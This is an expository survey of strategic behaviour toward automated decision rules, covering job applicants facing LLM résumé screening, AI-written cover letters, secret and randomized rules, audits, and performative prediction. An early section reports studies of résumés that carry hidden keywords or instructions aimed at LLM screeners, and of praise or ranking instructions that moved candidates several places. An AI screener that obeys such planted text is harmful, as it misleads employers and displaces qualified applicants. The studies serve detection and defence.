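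## How do job applicants respond to automated screening?

A job applicant only has to change a document, whereas the participants in Kenya had to change how they used their phones. Employers first meet most applicants through résumés and cover letters that the applicants write themselves, and language models have made writing almost effortless. In the standard model, this is a sharp drop in the cost function for one kind of feature. Meanwhile, employers use software for more of the reading, including language models that score and rank applicants.

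Some applicants respond by hiding text in their résumés where only software will read it. Many more let a language model write their cover letters, which is legal and often encouraged. People also describe themselves differently when they expect a machine to judge them.

### Hidden text in résumés

A résumé file can contain text that software extracts but a human reader can't see. Security researchers call such text prompt injection when it is meant to steer a language model. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for it in 196,682 résumés from the recruitment platform hireEZ. Of these, 83,277 came from the platform's system for matching applicants to jobs, between July 2024 and November 2025. The other 113,405 came from employers' applicant-tracking software and went back to July 2019.

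Their main detector first checks each piece of text in the file for signs that it wouldn't show on the page, such as too little contrast with the background. A language model then classifies the flagged pieces as deliberately hidden or harmless, because leftovers such as fragments of a watermark can also be invisible. A second, slower detector compares the extracted text with images of the pages to find words missing from the images.

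Zhang and colleagues' main detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%, for deliberately hidden text. After checking samples by hand, the researchers estimated that 86.1% of the flagged résumés contained it. They call the 1% figure a lower bound because the detector may miss cases, but their own checks don't quite support that. Among 62,029 résumés that both of their detectors processed, the main one flagged 793, of which about 110 were probably false alarms. The second detector found only 41 genuine cases that the first had missed. On these figures, the true rate is slightly below the flagged rate. The researchers also read 100 résumés that both detectors had passed and found no hidden text, but a sample that small can't rule out a rate of up to about 3% among such résumés. So 1% is a reasonable estimate, but the true rate could be higher or lower.

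In the employers' records, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from the second half of 2019 to the end of 2023. It rose to about 1.2% in both halves of 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The paper's abstract describes a noticeable increase over the past one to two years, but by the end of the series the rate was back to its pre-2024 level. The rate in the matching system also fell, from about 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. The estimated number of such résumés in that system still grew, because the total number of résumés grew faster than the rate fell.

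Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the peak and that fear of detection ended it. They have no data on what applicants knew or feared, so both explanations are guesses.

In 2019, applicants were already hiding keywords from human readers to get past older software that searches résumés for matching terms, so the practice did not begin with language models. More than 90% of the flagged résumés in both sets contain only hidden text of this kind, such as lists of skills, work experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement. The rest contain instructions to the model. In a test on 10,000 résumés, two general-purpose detectors of prompt injection caught only 5% and 7% of the cases, because a hidden list of skills reads like any other part of a résumé.

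A hidden list of skills is a lie only if the applicant lacks them. The researchers call all résumés with such lists malicious but don't report checking whether the applicants had the skills. The study counts attempts and can't show how many succeeded, because the records include no hiring decisions and the researchers chose not to test hidden text on live screening systems. HireEZ supplied the résumés, employs one of the researchers, and uses both detectors in its products. The résumés are private, so outsiders can run the published code on other résumés but can't recheck these results.

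### What extra text does to a ranking

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, tested whether text that adds no qualification can change a language model's ranking. They wrote ten artificial résumés for an IT support job and asked GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 to rank them. They then added either a sentence praising the candidate or one telling the model how to rank the candidate.

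When all ten candidates had the same experience and only one résumé contained the extra sentence, DeepSeek moved that résumé up by about 4 places on average, whether the sentence was praise or an instruction. The largest possible average gain was 4.5 places, because the average starting position was 5.5 and a résumé can't rise above first. GPT-4o-mini moved the résumé up by only 0.6 places for praise and 2.4 for an instruction.

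In another test, five candidates had ten years of experience and five had only five. Adding an instruction to one of the weaker résumés moved it up by an average of 6.5 places with DeepSeek and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini. The average starting rank of the five weaker résumés can't be worse than 8, so with DeepSeek a résumé with the instruction must have finished between first and second on average, ahead of almost everyone with twice the experience.

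The advantage shrinks as more applicants use the trick. When the candidates were equally experienced, the extra text gave almost no benefit with DeepSeek once eight or more of the ten résumés contained it. This could happen even if the text still influenced the model, because a ranking has only one first place. The largest possible average gain falls from 4.5 places when one résumé contains the text to 2.5 when five do and zero when all ten do.

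When an applicant adds text to a résumé and rises four places in the ranking, four others who changed nothing each drop one place. They then have a reason to add the text too. If everybody does, the ranking ends up roughly where it started, but anyone who then removes the text is likely to drop. The standard model of strategic classification leaves out this competition between applicants.

The experiment used one job and a simple measure of quality, and neither model is among the newest. Real screening software often splits a résumé into fields such as skills and education before scoring it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that crude instructions are often lost in that step, which may be why applicants more often hide keywords. Baxi and colleagues tested only praise and instructions, so neither study shows whether hidden keywords work.

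### When everyone can send a tailored letter

Writing a cover letter for a particular job used to take time, so employers could learn something about an applicant from the effort. Spence's argument about education implies that employers can learn nothing about an applicant from a letter that everyone can produce with a single click.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied how this happened on Freelancer.com, where workers apply for small jobs by naming a price and writing a short proposal. Their data cover about 2.7 million applications for coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model grade how closely proposals addressed the job, on a scale from 0 to 18. They also measured how long workers took to apply after opening a job post, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

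Even this small effort was informative. A worker's proposals were more tailored when she spent longer on them. Among workers who got the job, each extra point of tailoring was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance of finishing it with a five-star rating. Employers seem to have known this, since a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring (about 3 points) helped a worker as much as lowering her price by $26.

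In April 2023, the platform introduced a tool that writes a proposal with one click. In the last months of the data, proposals written with the tool scored an average of 11.9 for tailoring, compared with 5.2 for proposals written before ChatGPT. Among workers using the tool, those who spent longer on a proposal sent less tailored ones. Across all applications, tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would do the job well, and employers valued a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring at only $15.

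Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the tool's introduction in more detail, using 5.8 million applications from eight months of 2023. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, so the researchers could compare them with the others. Using it raised tailoring, measured by how many of the job post's keywords a letter shared, by 1.3 standard deviations. Tailoring rose most for workers whose earlier letters were the least tailored. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and hearing back from the employer fell by 52%. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, and the correlation also fell for letters written without it, so people who still wrote their own letters lost part of the reward for tailoring them.

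Employers began to rely more on workers' records. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between a worker's reputation score and hearing back rose by 22%. In Galdin and Silbert's data, an increase of one standard deviation in reputation was worth the same to employers as a $28 lower price before ChatGPT and a $46 lower price by 2024. A work history is harder to fake than a letter, but newcomers don't have one, and a good letter had been one of the few ways they could stand out.

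Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals carry no information. There, employers hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. One reason is that abler workers tend to charge more, so employers who choose by price are less likely to hire them. Employers lose almost nothing, because they pay the less able workers lower wages.

Nobody has observed these shifts in hiring. In the real data, employers still gave some weight to tailored proposals after ChatGPT's release and were about as sensitive to price as before. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, prices or wages in the five months after the tool's launch, although they warn that the long-term effect may differ.

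Two field experiments in *Labor market signals* (2026) also found that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews. Most of the improvement was in standard passages that matter little to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models valued good human-written letters more. This helps the people who write such letters only if recruiters can recognize the letters as human-written, and employers on Freelancer.com could not.

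The problem goes beyond one platform. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright ran experiments on whether hiring managers can still judge expertise from résumés and cover letters when applicants use tools like ChatGPT (Columbia Business School, 2025). Cui and colleagues summarize the results as showing that generative AI can make screening less accurate.

### Performing for a machine

Applicants may change their answers just because they know software will assess them. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, compared how people present themselves to AI and to human assessors. They ran twelve studies with more than 13,000 participants, according to the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025). People who expected an AI assessor tried to appear more analytical and less intuitive because they believed AI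 gives analytical traits the most weight (Rotterdam School of Management, 2025). This belief reflects a common view that machines process facts purely rationally and have no feeling for emotion or intuition.

An employer can change applicants' answers just by announcing that software will assess them, even if it keeps its rule secret. Suppose it built the rule from answers that past applicants gave to human interviewers. After the announcement, new applicants will play down their intuition even if the rule rewards it. Goergen and colleagues note that new laws require organizations to disclose that they use such tools.

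Applicants don't become more analytical by describing themselves that way, so this is not improvement. It may not even help them, because a general belief about which traits automated systems score highly is a poor guide to a particular rule, as were the guesses of the Kenyan participants who hadn't seen the formula.

### Applicants with unequal tools

Some applicants have better language models or know better how to use them. An employer that sets its cutoff to account for the best tools will turn away qualified applicants with worse ones, just as the lender turned away qualified members of the group that found it harder to raise its scores.

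To reduce the advantage of applicants with better language models, Cohen, Hong and colleagues propose in *Two Tickets Are Better Than One* (2025) that the employer run every résumé through its own language model and consider the new version alongside the submitted one. Suppose two applicants would each score 5 with a résumé they wrote themselves. One has a model that adds 2 points and the other has a model that adds 1, so they submit résumés that score 7 and 6. A cutoff of 7 accepts only the first. If the employer's model raises the second résumé to 7, both applicants are accepted.

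In this example, the scheme works because rewriting has a limit. If the employer's model could also raise the first résumé from 7 to 8, a gap would remain, and the employer might need a second round of rewriting to close it. The scheme also can't restore the information that effort used to provide, because once the employer has polished every application, the quality of the writing no longer distinguishes careful applicants from careless ones.

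### An opaque and unreliable filter

Calling these responses manipulation assumes that the employer's rule would work well if applicants didn't try to influence it. Applicants could reply that they can't see the filter and that it doesn't measure their ability reliably. Zhang and colleagues assume that applicants know automated screening is common but can't observe or test the system they face. Baxi and colleagues' results also suggest that such filters are unreliable, because a model that moves a résumé up four places for a sentence of praise is probably responding to other irrelevant wording, including wording that honest applicants chose by chance.

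Applicants also have less reason to expect a careful reading. On Freelancer.com, the average number of applications per coding job rose from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 after, and an application's chance of success fell by more than half. Employers never read many of these applications. In *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* (Tuck School of Business), Galdin says employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. Cawley (2026) reports in *Neither side thinks hiring is working* that young job seekers are now rewriting their résumés for fear of sounding like AI.

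This defense is convincing for changes in wording. If a filter looks for "client service" and a qualified applicant has written "customer support," changing the phrase prevents a screening mistake. A language model can do the same for a good programmer who writes poor English. Galdin and Silbert think language models could also improve matching in less crowded markets by helping workers explain which kinds of jobs they want.

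The argument that applicants are only making up for bad screening is less convincing when they hide text in a résumé for the software to read. An applicant who has the skills can usually list them where a person will see them, so hiding them is mainly useful if a human reader would object. The applicant may also take the place of a better candidate who faced the same filter. The harm depends on how many of the applicants who hide text are qualified. If most are, the hidden text may partly make up for bad screening. Employers could find out by comparing the visible qualifications of applicants flagged for hidden text with those of the people they hired.

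## Would secrecy, randomness or audits work better?

Raising the lender's cutoff to 7 hurts qualified applicants who start below it. If nobody responded to the rule, the lender could use a cutoff of 5 and avoid that harm. It might be able to lower the cutoff to 5 by keeping the rule secret, making acceptance partly random, or checking what applicants claim.

### Secrecy and the guesses it produces

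Applicants can't game a rule they know nothing about. But Hardt and colleagues doubted that secrecy could last, because information leaks and outsiders can work out a rule from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of SCHUFA, a German credit score with a secret formula, which campaigners tried to reconstruct from volunteers' data. When a rule is secret, applicants respond to their guess at it, which may be wrong.

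Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as a rule's error when people respond to their guess at it, minus its error when they respond to the rule itself. If the price is positive, the rule-maker would do better to publish. In the score example, it depends heavily on which way people guess wrong:

| Secret cutoff | Applicants' guess | Error if secret | Error if published | Price of opacity |
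|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.9 | 20% | 0% | +20 points |
| 7 | 7.1 | 1% | 0% | +1 point |
| 5 | 5.1 | 19% | 20% | −1 point |
| 5 | 4.9 | 0% | 20% | −20 points |

Suppose the secret cutoff is 7 and applicants think it is 6.9. Everyone who starts between 4.9 and 6.9 raises their score to 6.9 and stops. The lender rejects every qualified applicant who started below 7. The guess is wrong about only 1% of scores, but it changes the decision for 20% of applicants, because everyone who raises their score stops at 6.9, where the guess is wrong.

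Ghalme and colleagues define the enlargement set as the people who get a different decision when the rule is secret. They prove that the published rule would have accepted all of them, so secrecy hurts those who are qualified. They also prove that secrecy increases the overall error rate whenever this set is more than twice as large as the group the published rule misjudges. The changed decisions can at most correct all of the published rule's errors, and every other change is a new error.

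They tested this on simulated applicants who each guessed the rule from a sample of its past decisions. The applicants' scores followed a bell curve, and the rule was the hardened one from Hardt and colleagues. When applicants had seen only a few decisions, secrecy raised the rule's error rate by about 50 percentage points. The increase leveled off at about 30 points once they had seen around 100 decisions, even though their guesses were by then almost exactly right. It stayed so large partly because nearly half the population was qualified but had to change their features to be accepted.

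In a test on 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper, keeping the rule secret lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few decisions, and still by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had seen few decisions, roughly half of the qualified ones were denied loans they would have got if the same rule had been public. People with few contacts on the site would have fewer decisions to learn from, so secrecy would hurt them most. The test used Prosper's own risk scores as labels, so it doesn't show who would have repaid.

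These results concern a lender that hardens its rule as if applicants knew it, then hides the rule. A lender that hides an ordinary rule may do better, as the last row of the table shows. Ghalme and colleagues acknowledge that hiding a hardened rule can also make it more accurate, as it did in the Kenyan experiment. Payments in that experiment rose smoothly with the prediction, so people who guessed the rule slightly wrong lost little money, whereas a loan applicant who just misses a cutoff gets no loan.

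### Telling people part of the rule

A rule-maker can also reveal part of a rule. A technology firm might tell candidates that the interview will cover lists and binary trees, or a lender might say that it ignores collateral. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models this with people who start with the same beliefs about which rules are likely. The rule-maker announces a set of possible rules that includes the real one. People discard the others, then make whatever change gives them the best chance of acceptance after subtracting the effort or expense it takes.

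Suppose the lender has to use a cutoff of 6, and applicants think any cutoff from 0 to 10 is equally likely. If the lender reveals nothing, an extra point raises an applicant's chance of approval by 10 percentage points. The point costs 1 unit and that gain is worth 0.2, so nobody raises their score, and the lender wrongly rejects the 10% of applicants between 5 and 6. If it publishes the cutoff, it instead wrongly accepts the 10% between 4 and 5.

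Now suppose the lender announces that the cutoff is somewhere between 5.5 and 7. Each point gained within that range raises the chance of acceptance by two-thirds, which is worth more than it costs, so anyone who tries to raise their score will go to 7. Doing so is worthwhile only for people who start above 5, so the lender makes no errors.

The applicants spend as much as they would if the cutoff were 7, so a lender free to change its cutoff could just publish 7. However, Cohen and colleagues show that partial disclosure can beat even the best published rule. In one example, two-thirds of people are qualified, and the rest can copy their profile with effort equal to 75% of the value of being accepted. If the unqualified people know that the rule accepts this profile, they copy it, and the rule is right about only two-thirds of the population. If they think the chance that the rule accepts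 it is below 75%, they don't copy it, and the rule is always right.

Finding the best announcement is NP-hard when applicants' beliefs can take any form, even if the rule uses a single score. It becomes manageable if applicants consider every possible rule equally likely. The rule-maker must also know what applicants believe, and those beliefs will change as applicants compare results. An applicant's best response can also be intractable to compute, so the model may require more calculation than real applicants can do.

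### Hiding a rule that keeps changing

Secrecy can also make it harder for the rule-maker to learn. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies people who arrive one at a time and a rule-maker who can revise the rule after each one. If the rule-maker hides the current rule, people respond to a weighted average of past rules, much as college applicants look at earlier years' admission cutoffs. Each step back in time multiplies a rule's weight by *γ*, a number between 0 and 1.

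In the worst case, hiding the rule multiplies the number of mistakes by 1/(1 − *γ*) or by *k*, depending on the setting. Here *γ* reflects how long people remember past rules, and *k* is the largest number of starting profiles that people can turn into the same final profile. If *γ* is 0.9, the first factor is 10, and a new rule must be in force for seven rounds before it makes up more than half of the average that people respond to.

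The factor *k* arises because people who don't know the rule may change their features and still be rejected. When the rule is public, someone who can't meet it doesn't change their features, so the rule-maker sees a rejected person's real features. When the rule is hidden, a rejected person could have started from any of *k* profiles, so the rule-maker learns less from each mistake.

Shao and colleagues assume that some rule would classify everyone correctly once people respond to it, and that the rule-maker doesn't choose rules at random. They compare only worst cases. They also assume that people respond to old rules, so their comparison doesn't apply if secrecy stops people from responding at all.

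### Legal arguments for and against secrecy

Firms have legal reasons for secrecy besides fear of gaming. Cohen and colleagues mention trade secret law, which protects the formulas of credit-scoring companies such as FICO, and privacy law, including the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. But the same regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected loan applicants to the specific reasons. Each explanation reveals a little of the lender's rule, so the lender can't keep it completely secret.

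Explaining lending decisions can help unqualified applicants imitate qualified ones. This is a serious concern if a feature is easy to change and changing it doesn't make repayment more likely. But it is a poor reason to hide features that people can't change, or can change only by becoming better borrowers. For example, a lender should want applicants to know that paying bills on time counts. If only some features are easy to fake, fear of gaming doesn't justify keeping the whole formula secret. The lender could disclose the other features, or explain the main reasons for a rejection without publishing exact weights.

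Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find a rule's mistakes. A rejected applicant who doesn't know what information the lender used can't tell whether any of it was wrong.

### Leaving acceptance partly to chance

Randomness can discourage gaming even when everyone knows the odds. In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020), one example has two equally common profiles, and only people with the higher one are qualified. Copying the higher profile cancels half the benefit of acceptance. Any rule without randomness is right about half the population, because it either treats both profiles the same or leads everyone to adopt the one it accepts. Suppose instead that the rule always accepts the higher profile and accepts the lower one half the time. Copying then raises a person's chance of acceptance by only 50 percentage points, which leaves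 no net gain, so nobody changes profile and accuracy rises to 75%.

Randomness improves accuracy here because the rule-maker can't raise the cutoff any further. It also helps when some changes cost nothing, since a fixed rule can't separate people who can switch freely between profiles. In the score example, a published cutoff of 7 is already perfectly accurate, so randomness can only reduce what applicants spend. Suppose the chance of a loan rises steadily from zero at a score of 4 to 100% at 6. An extra point costs 1 unit and adds 50 percentage points to the chance of a loan, which is also worth 1 unit, so nobody changes their score. The lender's error rises from zero to 5%, but qualified applicants spend nothing.

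Braverman and Garg judge rules by accuracy minus what qualified people spend on changing their features. They prove that, for a broad class of cost functions on a single feature, at least one of the best rules by this measure gives nobody a reason to change that feature. If a loan is worth 1, the random rule in the score example gets 0.95 and the cutoff of 7 gets 0.90.

But the lender will be tempted to drop the random rule. If nobody changes their score, the lender can see who is qualified and would do better to accept everyone from 5 up. Applicants who expect this will start adding points again. Braverman and Garg prove that the same temptation exists for every random rule that is more accurate than all fixed ones, for the same class of costs. The law may also require a rule-maker to treat identical applicants the same way. And if several lenders use random rules, applicants can try them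 all. Someone with a 50% chance at each of five lenders has a 97% chance of getting at least one loan.

Noisy features remove the lender's temptation to change the cutoff. Suppose each score the lender sees is off by a random amount of up to 1 point in either direction, and the cutoff is 5. The chance of acceptance again rises from zero at a true score of 4 to 100% at 6, so no applicant tries to raise their score. The lender can't do better by changing the cutoff, because it never sees the true scores, and applicants who appear to score above 5 are more likely than not to be qualified. Braverman and Garg also construct cases where noise raises accuracy and makes it equal across groups with different costs. It would be easier for a regulator to limit the information lenders receive than to check whether they really draw lots.

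All this assumes that the rule-maker already knows how people will respond. If it is still learning, hiding the drawn rule can be harmful. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, cite an earlier finding that a rule-maker that hides the drawn rule may keep making extra mistakes at a constant rate. If people see the rule before responding, that rate can fall toward zero.

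Hutton and colleagues therefore let people see the rule. One of their algorithms sometimes accepts everyone, so that nobody has a reason to change their features and the rule-maker can test every candidate rule on the real ones. Otherwise it picks at random from the rules that have not yet failed a test. With 1,000 candidate rules and 10,000 applicants, it would accept about 260 people without screening.

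If some rule is perfect, randomness improves the worst-case guarantee only in fairly short runs. If no rule is perfect, another algorithm makes more mistakes than the best single rule, but the number of extra mistakes grows roughly with the square root of the number of people, which matches the best possible rate when nobody games the rule. For 10,000 people, ignoring constants and logarithms, this algorithm guarantees at most about 100 extra mistakes, compared with about 1,000 for the previous best method. Both results require the rule-maker to know which changes people can make.

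### Audits and penalties

A lender can also use audits to make faking risky. Suppose applicants in the score example add points by making false claims, such as inflating their income. The lender checks one applicant in five and fines anyone it catches 10 units. The expected fine is 0.2 × 10 = 2 units, which is what the loan is worth, so nobody gains by faking. The lender can then return the cutoff to 5 without making errors, and qualified applicants no longer have to reach 7.

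Fewer checks would do if a caught faker also loses the loan, as in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026). In their model, faking stops when

chance of detection × (value of acceptance + penalty) ≥ gain from faking.

If a loan is worth 2 units and the fine for faking is 10, a caught faker loses 12, so checking one applicant in six is enough to deter faking. The gain from faking is how much better it is than the person's next best option, which may be honest improvement. In one example, an applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or misreport her assets at a cost of 0.2, plus 2 more if she is caught. If the lender checks 5% of asset reports, lying costs 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 on average, so she lies. If it checks 40%, lying costs 1.0 on average, so she earns the credential. Audits therefore let a lender keep using a feature that predicts repayment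 well but is easy to fake, whereas a hardened rule would give that feature little weight.

Audits also catch honest people by mistake. Suppose the lender wrongly flags honest applicants a tenth as often as it catches fakers. If it catches one faker in six, it also flags one in 60 qualified applicants, each of whom loses the loan and pays the fine, a total loss of $3,600 at $300 a unit. Averaged over all qualified applicants, the loss is 0.2 units, half the social burden of a published cutoff of 7, but it falls entirely on the few who are wrongly flagged. Doubling the audits would double the number of honest applicants flagged without deterring anyone else. In a simple version of their model, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that accuracy peaks at the lowest audit rate that stops gaming.

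A lender could deter faking just as well by catching only one faker in 60 and raising the fine to 118 units. It would pay for fewer checks and lose fewer good customers, so a firm that ignores the harm to people it wrongly accuses will choose the largest fine it can. But each wrongly accused person would lose $36,000. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a planner who counts this harm prefers more checks and smaller penalties, provided the harm grows faster than the penalty.

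Stopping people who have little to lose if caught may take more audits than it is worth, so the best policy can leave some faking. The model assumes that the lender announces its audit rate and sticks to it, and that the chance of detection depends on which facts people fake rather than by how much. If large lies are easier to catch, people may tell smaller lies about several features instead. Deciding what to audit is NP-hard when people can fake through overlapping sets of features and the lender has a fixed audit budget.

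Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, had already studied how a social services agency should use a limited number of audits. In their model, people lose nothing by lying unless the agency catches them, and an audit always reveals the truth, so the agency never penalizes honest people. Without audits, the agency can ensure honest answers only by ignoring everything people report about themselves.

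When everyone above a threshold gets help, the best policy is to audit every kind of suspicious report at the same rate. A report is suspicious if someone with the same verifiable facts could have gained by lying. If the agency checked one kind of claim less often, liars would choose that kind. If the fine is four times the value of the help, a caught liar loses the help and pays the fine, for a total of five times that value. Auditing 20% of suspicious reports is then enough to remove any expected gain from lying.

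The policy can be hard to carry out, because working out which reports could be lies is NP-hard in general. Determining whether any audit policy can make everyone honest is even harder. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti describe a 2023 follow-up by Estornell and others, in which spending part of the audit budget on helping people improve can be worthwhile.

Neither audit paper tests its policy on real applicants. Both also assume the auditor can tell a false claim from a true one, so they cover lying better than gaming in the strict sense. For example, if a Georgian household had really sold its livestock before being reassessed, an inspector would find nothing false in its answers.

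## What happens when the rule is retrained on people's responses?

A lender has to know something about how applicants will respond before it can harden a rule, randomize it or set an audit rate. Institutions often take the simpler approach of publishing a rule, waiting for new records and training the next rule on them. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the first conditions under which this retraining settles on a stable rule when people respond strategically. In the score example, the cutoff settles at 6, halfway between the unhardened cutoff of 5 and the ideal cutoff of 7.

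### Ten retrainings that stop at 6

Suppose the lender sets cutoffs in steps of 0.1 and eventually learns whether each applicant would have repaid, including those it rejected. It keeps the current cutoff unless another one makes fewer errors on the latest records.

With the cutoff at 5, everyone who started between 3 and 5 raises their score to exactly 5, and none of them will repay. A cutoff of 5.1 would reject this whole group and wrongly reject only the 1% of applicants between 5 and 5.1, so the lender expects an error of 1%. But when it publishes 5.1, everyone who started between 3.1 and 5.1 moves up to 5.1, and the actual error is 19%. The next retraining raises the cutoff to 5.2, and so on.

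| Published cutoff | Unqualified people at the cutoff | Qualified people at the cutoff | Actual error | Error the records predict one step up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 20% | 0% | 20% | 1% |
| 5.1 | 19% | 1% | 19% | 2% |
| 5.5 | 15% | 5% | 15% | 6% |
| 5.9 | 11% | 9% | 11% | 10% |
| 6.0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Each step replaces some of the unqualified people in the cluster with qualified ones, and the lender rejects the cluster only while most of the people in it are unqualified. After ten retrainings the cutoff reaches 6, the lowest of the Nash equilibria described earlier. Rejecting the cluster then gains the lender nothing, and a higher cutoff would also turn away the 1% of qualified people just above, so the cutoff stays at 6, with an error of 10%. If loans take a year to fall due, reaching 6 takes ten years.

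Publishing a cutoff of 7 would bring the actual error to zero, but the records collected under a cutoff of 6 give no indication of this. A cutoff of 7 has an error of 20% on those records because it turns away the qualified half of the cluster and everyone between 6 and 7.

Retraining leaves a lender's cutoff unchanged if it starts anywhere between 6 and 7, but not if it starts at 7.1. At 7.1, qualified applicants between 5 and 5.1 give up and present their original scores, so a cutoff of 5 would make no errors on the recorded scores. Retraining lowers the cutoff to 5 and then raises it to 6.

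How the lender breaks ties also matters. When the cutoff is 6, nobody presents a score between 4 and 6, so every cutoff from 4.1 to 6 fits the records equally well. A lender that chose the lowest would drop to 4.1, return to 5 in the next round and repeat the climb forever.

### Stable rules and optimal rules

Perdomo and colleagues write *θ* for the numbers that specify a rule, such as a cutoff or a set of weights. Their distribution map *D* assigns to each *θ* the distribution *D*(*θ*) that the rule induces. The performative risk of a rule is its expected loss on that distribution:

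PR(*θ*) = average loss of rule *θ* on *D*(*θ*).

The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. If it only counts errors, the performative risk of a cutoff *t* in the score example is the error rate given earlier, |*t* − 7|/10.

A performatively optimal rule has the lowest performative risk. In strategic classification, this is the hardened rule, or Stackelberg solution. A performatively stable rule has the lowest loss of any rule on the distribution it induces, so retraining on that distribution returns the same rule. In the score example, every cutoff from 6 to 7 is stable, but only 7 is optimal.

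The distribution map describes how the population changes with the rule, but not why. Podimata considers this the main difference between performative prediction and other models of strategic behavior. Those models start from what people want, whereas performative prediction assumes only that the population changes smoothly with the rule. The framework therefore also covers cases where nobody is gaming the rule. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

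Perdomo and colleagues analyze a similar case with a biased coin, and their formulas also apply to the bank example. Suppose the bank predicts a default rate of 50% + *θ* for a risky group of customers and 50% − *θ* for a safe group. If everyone paid the same interest rate, 70% of the risky group and 30% of the safe group would default. When the bank bases interest rates on its predictions, the risky group's default rate rises by 0.2*θ* and the safe group's falls by 0.2*θ*.

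The bank starts with *θ* at 20 points and predicts that 70% of the risky group will default, but 74% do. Retraining raises *θ* to 24 points, then 24.8, and it settles at 25. The bank then predicts a 75% default rate for the risky group, which matches the actual rate.

This stable rule is not optimal, because its average squared error is 0.1875 at 25 points, while the minimum is 0.1833 at 33.3 points. There, the bank predicts that 83% of the risky group will default, and 77% do. A bank that cares only about squared error does better by overstating the risk, because charging risky customers more makes more of them default, which makes their defaults easier to predict. If the bank retrained on those records, it would lower its prediction to 77%, so the optimal rule is not stable.

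In *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish two ways to reduce performative risk. Learning fits the rule to the current population, and steering moves the population to where predictions are more accurate. When the lender in the score example raises its cutoff from 6 to 7, its error on the current records rises by 10 points, and the applicants' response then lowers the error by 20 points. Retraining never makes this change because it fits the rule only to the current records.

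A lender can check whether its rule is stable by retraining once on its own data. It can't check optimality this way, because those data don't show how people would respond to other rules. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable rules to echo chambers, where nothing we hear challenges what we believe.

### When retraining converges

Long before machine learning, researchers asked whether a prediction can stay true after it is published. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a published forecast would change the economy and so turn out wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that some forecast will come true if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. For example, if a forecast of 0% leads to an outcome above 0%, and a forecast of 100% leads to one below 100%, then the forecast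 and the outcome must be equal somewhere in between. This shows that a stable forecast exists, but not that repeatedly correcting a forecast will lead to it.

Perdomo and colleagues' theorem says when repeated correction works. It uses three constants:

- *ε* is the sensitivity of the population. If two rules differ by one unit, turning one induced distribution into the other takes an average shift of at most *ε* per person.
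- *β* is the smoothness of the loss. Training adjusts a rule by following the slope of the loss, and this slope changes by at most *β* when a person's data or the rule's parameters change by one unit.
- *γ* is the strong convexity of the loss. The slope rises by at least *γ* for each unit that the rule moves away from the best one, so the loss has a single minimum with a definite curve around it.

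If *εβ*/*γ* is below 1, there is exactly one stable rule, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. After *k* retrainings, the distance to the stable rule is at most (*εβ*/*γ*)*ᵏ* times the initial distance. With a factor of 0.5, ten retrainings shrink the distance about a thousandfold. With a factor of 0.9, it can take 44 retrainings to bring the distance below 1% of its initial value.

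The proof compares what happens when a lender retrains from two different rules, a distance *d* apart:

1. The two populations differ by at most *εd* per person, by the definition of *ε*.
2. The best rule for the first population has a slope of zero there. On the second population, the same rule has a slope of at most *βεd*.
3. The slope grows by at least *γ* per unit of distance from the minimum. The best rule for the second population is therefore at most (*εβ*/*γ*)*d* away from the best rule for the first.

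So retraining brings the two rules closer together whenever *εβ*/*γ* is below 1. If one rule is already stable, retraining leaves it unchanged and moves the other toward it. In the bank example, *β* and *γ* are both 2 and *ε* is 0.2, so the factor is 0.2. The bank's distance from the stable rule falls from 5 points to 1 and then to 0.2.

Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. One of Perdomo and colleagues' examples works like a traffic forecast. An app scores a road's expected congestion from 0 (clear) to 1 (jammed). If the score is 0.5 or more, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear. If the score is lower, they all take the road and it jams. An app that retrains on the results will alternate between forecasting 1 and 0. No stable forecast exists, because the drivers' response changes abruptly at 0.5.

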